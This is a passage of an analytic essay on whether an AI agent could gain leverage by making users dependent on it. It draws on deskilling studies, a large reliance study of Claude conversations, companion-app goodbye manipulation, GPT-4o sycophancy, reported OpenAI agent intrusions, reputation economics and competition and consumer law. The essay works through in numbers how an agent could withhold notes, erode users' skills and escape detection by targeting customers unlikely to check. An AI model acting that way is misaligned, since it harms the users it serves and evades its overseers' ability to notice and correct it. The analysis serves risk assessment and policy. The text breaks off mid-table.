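All of this came from tests given immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some of the drop may reflect annoyance at losing the assistant rather than lost ability. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes a field experiment which suggests that the effect isn't confined to short online sessions. Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor. The students with this access had practice grades 48% higher than those without the tutor, but their grades were 17% lower in a later exam taken without it.

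Access to AI doesn't always have this effect. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave people an assistant for fraction problems that offered guidance by default and complete answers only on request. In a later test without AI, they got 62% right, against 65% for people who had never had the assistant. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable loss. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that some of the gains from AI carried over to a follow-up exercise without it, with no measurable harm from prior use. But that exercise came straight after the main task and did not require the same skills on a new problem.

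Maier and colleagues also tested a remedy by showing some participants, between problems, a message about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The message roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer and raised their odds of solving a test problem by about 50%, although the confidence interval for the second effect just includes zero. Those who saw it were about as likely as the others to use the assistant at least once. A designer can also easily increase requests for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) shows that people requested more help with logic puzzles when it became cheaper to request. So an assistant can cause skill loss without spending anything, but a short message may be enough to prevent some of it.

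### Skills that people already have

The best-known evidence on established skills comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at procedures done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

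The study compared two periods, without random assignment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the main criticisms. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Other measures, such as the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

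A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
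|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI phase differed significantly from its results before it. This trial was not randomised either. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a loss among the beginners. Three of the beginners also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

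The two studies also took their measurements at different stages of AI use. The Polish doctors did these procedures without AI while still using it in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, an agent can't rely on the loss the way Salop and Scheffman's firm can rely on damage it has made irreversible. But if doctors needed months to recover, their hospital would still be in a weaker position in any dispute during that time.

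There is fairly good evidence that asking an AI for answers can impair learning something new, at least in the short run. The evidence that it weakens established skills is thin and contradictory. None of these studies measured whether people with weaker skills conceded anything to an AI system or its provider. Losing skills also makes people dependent only on AI in general, which does little to make one particular assistant hard to replace.

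### What a weakened partner is worth

The bargaining examples so far have kept V, the total value of the joint work, fixed while the agent reduced the company's alternative. But a programmer who can no longer debug may also work less effectively with the assistant. She may miss more of its mistakes and give it vaguer instructions, which would reduce V.

With V = 100, a = 10 and b = 40, the Nash split gives the assistant 35. Suppose the programmer's fading skills take 20 off the company's alternative and d off the value of the joint work. The assistant's share is then

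(100 − d + 10 − 20)/2 = 45 − d/2

The assistant gains if d is less than 20 and loses if it is more. In general, under the Nash split, weakening a partner is worthwhile only if it harms the partner's alternatives more than it harms the joint work. The strategy does worse under the outside option principle when the company's alternative is too poor to affect the deal. At b = 40, the assistant gets half of V however far b falls, so any damage to V is a loss with no offsetting gain. If the company's alternative is worth 70 and falls to 50, the assistant gets 50 − d instead of 30, so it again breaks even at d = 20.

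The loss can also leave an agent no safer from replacement. If the operator would otherwise use a different assistant, that assistant would have to work with the same weakened programmer. When both assistants are worth d less to the operator, the difference in value between them stays the same, and so does how much the agent can misbehave before the operator replaces it.

The size of d depends on what people contribute alongside AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models human skill, effort and AI assistance as inputs that affect one another, so that help changes how much effort people make, which in turn changes their skills. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites conflicting evidence on whether skilled people get more out of AI, with less experienced workers gaining most in some studies and experts in others. If novices gain most, d is small because a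 user who has lost some skill can still do well with the assistant, but if experts gain most, d is larger because the agent benefits from the skill it is eroding. As AI systems take over more of a task, d probably shrinks, but the agent also has less to gain by making the user's unaided work worse, because that work is already a poor alternative.

The objection is much stronger against skill loss than against withheld notes. An assistant that remembers the whole project loses almost nothing when no one else can read its memory, so V barely changes while the cost of switching rises. An agent that planned carefully would try to damage only what the company could take elsewhere and keep everything that improved their joint work. The objection is also weaker for an agent that doesn't value the output. If it wants only to keep running, a poorer product matters to it only once the company starts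 cutting the agent's budget or goes out of business.

### Compared with theft, honest earning and good service

An agent with access to a payment account could steal money from it in seconds, while dependence takes months of good work to build. But theft carries a greater risk of getting caught. Suppose the agent values its position at 35 and would lose it, along with any gains, if anyone found out. Stealing 20 with a 30% risk of discovery has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 35 = 3.5. Creating dependence by leaving out the notes, for a gain of 10 and a 5% risk, is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 35 = 7.75. If the theft also carried only a 5% risk, it would be worth 17.25. Any advantage dependence has over theft therefore comes almost entirely from the risk that theft will be detected and punished.

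Earning money honestly carries less risk but requires things that many agents lack, such as paying clients and somewhere to keep the money. An agent can omit notes without either. But only agents that users already rely on have this advantage. Other agents would first have to win users with good work, which is also how they would earn money. Dependence also has fewer uses than money, since the agent can use it only to get things from this company.

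The closest alternative to cultivating dependence is being useful. In the bargaining examples, better service often benefited the assistant as much as sabotage did, and sometimes more. The assistant has to provide good service in either case, since a company would drop a bad assistant long before becoming dependent on it. Cultivating dependence therefore takes effort beyond good service, and the agent has to gain enough from it to justify that extra effort. The extra effort may be almost nothing, as with the notes, or it may be substantial, as when an agent has to build a closed file format or keep a user from finding out about a better tool. Dependence earned through good service needs no concealment, and the company has no reason to spend money on undoing it.

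Leverage that comes from being better than the alternatives lasts only as long as the assistant stays ahead. If a rival improves so much that the company's alternative rises from 40 to 70, the assistant has to improve as well or accept worse terms. With switching costs, the assistant can fall behind by up to the amount of those costs before the company leaves. An assistant that expects to remain the best can therefore write thorough notes at little loss. One that expects a better rival next year has a reason to leave them out, since this saves a minute of work now and may add weeks to its successor's work.

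## Would users notice, and does reputation punish it?

The comparison with theft assumed a 30% chance that someone discovers the stolen money and a 5% chance that someone discovers what the assistant did with the notes. Those numbers are illustrative, but the case for dependence over theft holds only if theft really is much more likely to be discovered.

A user can object only after noticing that leaving has become expensive and that the assistant's conduct is the reason. The company in the running example notices the expense a year late, when the provider raises its price. It may never work out the reason, because a careless assistant leaves behind the same undocumented module as one that deliberately made itself hard to replace. How much the provider's reputation suffers therefore depends on how likely customers are to notice both the expense and its cause.

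### Reliance in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that an AI assistant was undermining its users' judgment. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant, Claude. The team analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

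A small model first screened out conversations where none of this was likely to matter, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale, from "none" to "severe", for the potential for each kind of distortion and for four conditions that might make harm more likely, including reliance and dependency. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient, since "none" and "moderate" would both pass for a conversation that a human called "mild". The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

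| | Severe | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 |
| Potential for distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 |
| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 450 to 500 |

Reliance counts as severe when a user seems unable to function without the AI, and as moderate when the user has difficulty without it and takes many problems to it. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that people have a great many conversations with chatbots. If there were 100 million a day, a rate of 1 in 2,500 would mean 40,000 conversations a day.

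In the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, many users consulted Claude compulsively, dismissed therapy or family as inadequate, and worried about message limits. About a quarter had no other support left or had rejected it. In the most severe cases, some users avoided other sources of help even though Claude had recommended them. An agent trying to make users dependent would be unlikely to recommend other help.

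These figures measure potential and don't show intent. Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what users valued or what they did afterwards, so they rated whether a conversation was the kind that could disempower someone. They found signs of actual harm less often. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values, which they often said they regretted. Both figures are probably too low, since people seldom return to a chatbot to report regret. Anthropic writes that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask Claude what to do and it answers instead of turning the question back to them.

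The study also leaves out much of what matters for dependence. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. They exclude, for example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The programmer who forgets how to debug would probably not qualify either, although she has become more dependent by Emerson's definition. The missing project notes would not show up because the screening removed purely technical conversations. And since the researchers examined each conversation separately, they could not follow a user whose alternatives got worse over months.

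### What users approved of

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average. So most of the people in these conversations either saw nothing wrong or didn't mind.

Approval fell below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values or taken on a judgment that wasn't theirs, but stayed above average where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A user who loses a friend over sending a message Claude wrote has reason to complain, while one who now believes a conspiracy theory thinks Claude helped them see the truth. Users seem to withdraw approval when they recognise the harm, but a gradual loss of alternatives is easy to miss.

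These ratings are limited evidence, because people who rate conversations are not typical users, they rate the conversation as a whole, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Some of the approval may also be deserved, since a user in distress may have got help that was available nowhere else. But a provider that relied on ratings to detect this behaviour would probably miss it, and training on them might make the problem worse.

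### How long intrusions went unnoticed

An agent that breaks into a computer system should be much easier to catch. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion it had detected earlier that week (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). An autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, reaching a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Within days, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI is strengthening its monitoring of models in development, and that the incident led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI.

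Another intrusion took much longer to discover. According to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access on 18 June 2026 to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face incident. There is no evidence that the agent saw anyone's personal data. Even so, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that the prime minister complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive and announced a taskforce to review the incident.

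The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes an even longer delay. In September, an independent researcher found that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed only part of this activity in August. It has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

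Intrusions can also go unnoticed for months, and we can't tell from the known cases how many others remain undiscovered. This weakens the claim that dependence is the quieter strategy, at least if "quieter" means that it takes longer to discover. The bigger difference is in the evidence available afterwards. An intrusion usually leaves dated records, which is how OpenAI could find out in August what had happened in June, but when an assistant doesn't write notes, no log records the omission. Once an intrusion is discovered, nobody argues about whether the agent should have done it, whereas the provider of the coding assistant can say that the customer never asked for documentation.

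### When future profit keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) gives a standard economic model of when reputation is enough to deter a seller from cheating. It assumes that customers can enforce a bargain only by refusing to buy again. The seller then keeps its promises if the future profit it would lose by cheating, discounted to today's value, is greater than the gain. This requires a price far enough above the costs the seller would save by closing down, because a seller that only just covers those costs has no future profit to lose.

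Suppose a provider earns a profit of π a year from its customers, the interest rate is r, and cheating would bring a one-off gain of G. If customers find out for certain and all leave from next year on, the provider stays honest when

π/r > G

With a profit of 10 a year and an interest rate of 10%, the future business is worth 100 today, so a gain of 30 from cheating is not worth losing it.

Now suppose customers find out only with probability q. The expected loss shrinks in proportion, and the condition becomes

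qπ/r > G

The same condition holds if the provider cheats every year, gaining G and running the risk q each time. The table shows how quickly deterrence weakens as discovery becomes less likely.

| Chance that customers find out | Expected loss, with a yearly profit of 10 | Yearly profit needed to deter a gain of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | more than 3 |
| 30% | 30 | more than 10 |
| 5% | 5 | more than 60 |

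If cheating has a 5% chance of being discovered, the provider needs twenty times as much profit at stake to stay honest as it would if discovery were certain. Cheating for a gain of 6 would still leave it better off on average.

Delay has a similar effect if the provider can keep cheating in the meantime. Suppose customers are sure to find out, but leave three years later than in the first example. The lost business is then worth about 75 today instead of 100. By that time the provider has cheated four times, gaining 30 each time, for a total worth about 105 today. Because the gains exceed the loss, it cheats even though it knows it will lose every customer.

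Klein and Leffler's mechanism is also weaker here because it relies on customers punishing a cheating seller by taking their business elsewhere, and a provider that cultivates dependence makes leaving harder. Suppose 60 of the 100 in future profit comes from existing customers who are now too dependent to leave, and 40 from customers who have yet to sign up. Cheating puts only the 40 at risk, so customers would have to find out at least 75% of the time to deter a gain of 30. The penalty has to come mainly from prospective customers, who know less about the provider than existing ones do.

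How well reputation works also depends on how much buyers can tell about what they bought. Rogerson (1981) studied markets where buyers learn the quality of a good only when they consume it, and may misjudge it even then. Code that runs well but that nobody else can maintain is such a good, because the customer can use it every day without finding the defect. MacLeod's survey of how reputation and law enforce incomplete contracts shows that the value of repeat purchase as a safeguard depends heavily on what people are trading. In many cases, paying for performance works better. The company could, for example, hold back part of the fee until a different assistant has changed the payment module using only the notes. It would then discover any missing notes in the first week, so the provider could not gain from them undetected for a year.

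### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

In the model, customers have difficulty discovering the problem but leave once they do. Experiments on AI companions (chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support) cast doubt on the assumption that customers who know will leave.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a mental wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, used none in its 200 replies. Companion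 chatbots evidently don't have to behave this way, so the developer's aims probably matter.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it and to warn others about it.

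| Reply to "goodbye" | Further messages sent | Intention to quit | Intention to warn others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

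All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective was hinting at something left to say, which kept people for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after the neutral reply. It also did the app the least harm, since neither the intention to quit nor to warn others differed significantly from the neutral condition. The threatening and needy replies kept people for less time than the hint did and did the app far more harm.

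Yet people rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, including the harmless-looking hint, which still made them no more inclined to leave. Perhaps an extra minute of conversation is too small a harm to change apps over. Losing the ability to change assistants would be a much larger harm, so the result might not apply to users who understood that they were losing it.

None of these tactics made anyone dependent in the sense used here, because people's alternatives stayed as good as before. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps eventually lose a large share of their users, even though sessions are very long. Also, the people who rated their intention to quit had read a single exchange with a fictional app, and what people say they would do often differs from what they do.

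Given those limits, the experiments suggest that reputation affects which tactics survive more than whether manipulation happens at all. Testing alone could cause this, because a developer that tried all five replies and kept the one that held users longest without driving them away would drop the threats and keep the hint.

### A sycophantic update, withdrawn in days

The clearest case of reputation at work is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and later named emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns that such behaviour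 can raise.

GPT‑4o's flattery did well on short-term feedback but became an embarrassment once users could compare their conversations in public. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison called it a big story at the time, and several journalists had told him they wanted to cover it. Willison (2025) also quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

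This supports the critics' view that providers fear for their reputation. But the flattery was unusually easy to detect. Anyone could recognise it from a single screenshot, and a great many users saw it at the same time and remembered how the model had behaved the week before. OpenAI could also fix the problem easily by restoring the earlier version. None of this is true of missing notes. Each company sees only its own project, the damage appears months later, and by then withdrawing the model does not bring the notes back.

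### Do identical copies share one reputation?

A client who discovers that a human contractor left no documentation learns little about other contractors. Customers of an AI assistant, however, all deal with copies of the same model. If one copy leaves out documentation because the client seems unable to check, other copies will probably do the same with similar clients, so one discovery is evidence about all the copies.

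The penalty could be much larger if discoveries become public. Suppose each customer has an independent 5% chance of finding out that the provider is cheating, and any discovery drives every customer away. A provider that cheats ten customers then has about a 40% chance of being exposed, and one that cheats a hundred has a chance of over 99%. The larger provider would almost certainly lose all its business, so Klein and Leffler's condition applies in its original form. On these assumptions, cheating is much riskier for a large AI provider than for a small consultant.

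These assumptions are generous, though, because they require one customer's discovery to convince the rest, and a single company without notes looks like bad luck. Showing a pattern would mean comparing thousands of projects and finding that notes tend to be missing where customers are least able to check. The provider is in the best position to do that. Sharma and colleagues analysed their conversations without anyone reading a particular user's chats, and a provider could apply similar methods to whole projects. It has good reason to do so if the model is acting against its wishes, but very little if it plans to profit from captive customers. Exposure would then depend on outsiders, who rarely have the data.

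An agent could also avoid most of the risk by leaving out notes only for the few customers least likely to notice, but it would then give up most of the gain.

Reputational damage falls on the provider, and a model with its own goals does not automatically aim to protect the provider's profits. The damage affects the model only if the provider retrains or withdraws it. That penalty is severe for a model that aims to keep running, because one exposure can end every copy at once, as happened when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025. It would not deter a model that is indifferent to its own future. Customers also don't always want a model withdrawn, and some users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether later that year.

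### Frequent replacement

Willison notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates by the beginning of May 2025, less than a year after its launch. A model that will soon be retired has less to lose from being caught cheating. Suppose each further year in service is worth 10 to the model, the interest rate is again 10%, and the provider will retire it in three years whether or not it cheats. Those three years are worth about 25 today, so the model would cheat for an immediate gain of 30 even if it were certain to be caught, whereas a model that expected to stay in service indefinitely would not.

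But a model that will soon be replaced also has less to gain from dependence, because the gains tend to come late. If the company's dependence on the assistant benefits the model only after two years, a model with one year left has no reason to create it, unless it expects the dependence to delay its retirement or cares about what its successors achieve. Replacement therefore weakens reputation as a deterrent mainly when the gain comes early, as when an agent secures wider access within weeks.

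A provider's name outlasts its models, so its future business is at stake whichever version is running. Frequent updates still help the provider, because they make evidence about its models out of date. Suppose a company discovers in spring that last year's version left no notes on the company's payment module. If the company complains, the provider can reply, perhaps truthfully, that this version has been replaced and the current one documents everything. New customers can't easily check.

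## Is it more lawful than the alternatives?

Leaving notes out of a software project is more lawful than theft or hacking, but companies also get resources legally by selling, borrowing and buying. A provider that wants more influence therefore has no legal reason to trap its customers when it could earn money from them.

A model with goals of its own is in a different position because it can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, so anything it earns belongs to a person or a company. If it kept that money from its operator, it would be doing what counts as embezzlement when an employee does it. It therefore has few honest ways to earn money for itself, but it can still make others depend on it by omitting notes. A model trained to avoid illegal acts, but not to care whether users can manage without it, would avoid theft but could still create dependence in ways the law doesn't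 restrict.

### Competition law and economic dependence

In the United States and the EU, the general rules against excluding competitors apply mainly to firms that already have great market power. Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff alleging monopolisation must prove that the firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept it by something other than a better product, good management or luck. The second requirement is close to the distinction between cultivated and earned dependence. Article 102 of the EU's main economic treaty forbids the abuse of a dominant position, and EU courts presume dominance at a market share of about 50%.

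In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the company could lawfully build its own version of the software that runs Java programs, even though it was incompatible with the original. The court reasoned that a monopolist may develop a product that doesn't work with its rivals' products, and Microsoft's version ran faster. But Microsoft had also let developers believe that programs written with its Java tools would run on any system, when some ran properly only on Windows, and the court held that this deception was unlawful. By the same reasoning, a dominant provider could probably give its coding assistant a closed memory format, but it could not tell customers that the work was portable when it wasn't.

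Courts enforce these rules against the largest firms. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly with contracts that made it the default search engine, and his 2025 remedy also bars exclusive distribution contracts for Google's Gemini AI app. Google has appealed. A provider with a fifth of the market for coding assistants would rarely face such a case, even if its customers found it very hard to switch.

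Germany and France have laws that apply to smaller firms. Section 20 of the German competition act applies to a firm when another business has no sufficient and reasonable way of switching away from it and there is a clear imbalance of power between the two. These conditions closely match Emerson's ideas of dependence and power advantage. Since 2021 the section has protected large businesses as well as small ones, and it now also covers dependence on another business for access to data.

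The German rule forbids a stronger firm to hinder a dependent one unfairly, or to treat it differently from similar businesses without good reason, but it does not forbid making a business dependent in the first place. A price rise for all customers alike is therefore probably lawful under the rule, even if they pay it only because they can't leave. Businesses often enforce the rule by suing. In 2015 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied it in a case about a firm that specialised in tuning Porsches and needed Porsche to supply it.

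Article L420-2 of the French commercial code forbids a firm to abuse a customer's or supplier's economic dependence, for instance by refusing to sell. The abuse must also be capable of affecting competition, so a dispute with one small customer will rarely qualify. In 2020 the French competition authority fined Apple €1.1 billion, partly for abusing the dependence of independent shops that sold mainly Apple products. An appeals court later cut the total fine to about €372 million.

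Under both laws, the victim has a case only once the stronger firm exploits the dependence, so an agent that makes a company dependent but asks it for nothing breaks neither law.

### The right to take one's work elsewhere

The EU's Data Act helps customers earlier, because they don't have to prove dependence, market power or bad intent. Since September 2025 it has required providers of data-processing services to remove obstacles to switching. These services include cloud services, such as software that runs on the provider's machines, so the rule probably covers a hosted coding assistant. The contract may require at most two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

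How much a customer can take along is less clear. The right covers the customer's inputs and outputs and the data generated by its use of the service, but not the provider's trade secrets. The company in the running example could certainly export its code. It could argue that its use of the assistant also generated the project memory, but the provider could reply that the way its model organises that memory is a trade secret. The company also could not export notes that the assistant never wrote. National authorities enforce the act and each member state sets its own penalties, but there is no leading case on AI assistants yet.

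### Manipulation and artificial companions

Since February 2025, Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act has banned two practices that can create dependence. Point (a) covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and point (b) covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The bans apply to companies that sell AI systems and to those that use them, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

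An authority must show that the system materially distorted someone's behaviour and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under point (a) it must also show that the technique impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Neither point requires proof that distorting behaviour was the system's objective, because the effect is enough, so the bans could cover a model whose manipulation emerged in training. But an authority would struggle to argue that omitting an explanation is a technique, or that one programmer's fading skill is significant harm. These bans, too, have no leading case yet.

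China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, deal with dependence more directly. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It forbade providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It also required them to look for signs of dependence, to intervene, and to let users leave easily. Enforcing the ban on such design goals would require proof of what a provider had aimed for, which is difficult if the behaviour came from selection. Enforcing the duty to look for dependence would not require that proof. But the rules concern emotional dependence on a companion, so they would hardly cover a coding assistant that simulates no personality.

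California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and is narrower still. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI where a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged, but the legislature dropped that requirement. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

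### Addictive design in court

American courts have begun to hold companies liable for designs that keep people using a product. In the first such case to go to trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded a young woman $6 million (*Snapchat settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (*Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, Law360). The verdict isn't final, because Meta appealed in July (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, ABC News, 2026) and YouTube appealed within days (*YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, ABC News, 2026).

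No other jury in the Los Angeles test cases had reached a verdict by early November. One plaintiff settled with three companies and then dropped the remaining claims against Meta. The second trial ended before opening statements, when Snap settled days after Meta. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling early spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents from becoming public. Settling early also leaves other companies with few rulings on which designs are unlawful.

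The money came mainly from the states' cases. In August Meta settled with nearly all of the states and agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the settlement at $17.1 billion. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* puts it at up to $18 billion, of which $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube.

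These cases are hard to apply to a coding assistant. The teenagers in the second trial blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. A company that has to rebuild a module has lost only money, and American courts generally don't award damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases. A lawsuit against an AI companion would fit the precedent much better.

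The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view under the Act that TikTok had not adequately assessed and reduced the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (Verfassungsblog, 2026). It reached similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram in July, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. A preliminary finding can lead to a fine but does not impose one.

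### Two European proposals

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two laws that would go further, the KIDS Act for minors and the Digital Fairness Act for consumers in general. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is in force. In early December the Digital Fairness Act still had to pass through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). After adoption, companies would have another 12 months before it applied.

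Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers products that are designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or that foreseeably do so. Companies would have to let consumers switch off certain features, including those that simulate personal relationships, such as persistent prompts to keep talking. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) notes that the proposal links these relationship-simulating features to AI companions and general chatbots.

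The main dispute is over who has to act. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies test for their power to hold attention. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected this, partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Some members of the European Parliament want them off by default, and one called the opt-out approach a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. An off switch is especially weak against dependence, because people who depend on a feature are the least likely to feel able to turn it off.

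Other parts of the proposal apply more directly to leaving a service. Article 10 would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and a supporting list names ten practices that are always unfair, including making refusal deliberately complicated and repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. The tactics companion apps use when users say goodbye might fall under this list. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, add that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a commercial decision. Dependent users often keep using a service without buying anything new, so a law that covered only purchases would not protect them.

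Sibony and colleagues also welcome the proposal's recognition that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as their age or disability. But according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal's wording would require a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Someone who can no longer do their job without an AI assistant may be in a weak position and still have sound judgment.

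Under Article 14 of the KIDS Act, companions and general chatbots that minors can use must not simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains why this is hard to apply. A chatbot may tell a child that it missed them and invite them to come back. No single conversation looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot instead of on other people. Providers would have to predict before release where attachment turns into dependency.

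The same article would by default stop a chatbot from using what it learned in a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. In the coding example, a memory that nobody could export was the main obstacle to switching. The KIDS Act would deal with that problem by preventing the memory from building up, but it would also make the service less useful. Roeingh points out that a chatbot without memory could also miss that a child had mentioned suicide the evening before, which is presumably why the safety exception exists.

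### One assistant under all these rules

Suppose a German company with forty employees uses a coding assistant whose provider has a fifth of the market. The assistant never explains its work, stores its project memory in a closed format, and discourages the company from trying a second assistant. The table shows how the law would probably treat each act. The last row assumes that the user is a consumer rather than a company and that the EU has adopted the Digital Fairness Act as proposed.

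| Rule | Never teaches | Closed format | Discourages a second supplier |
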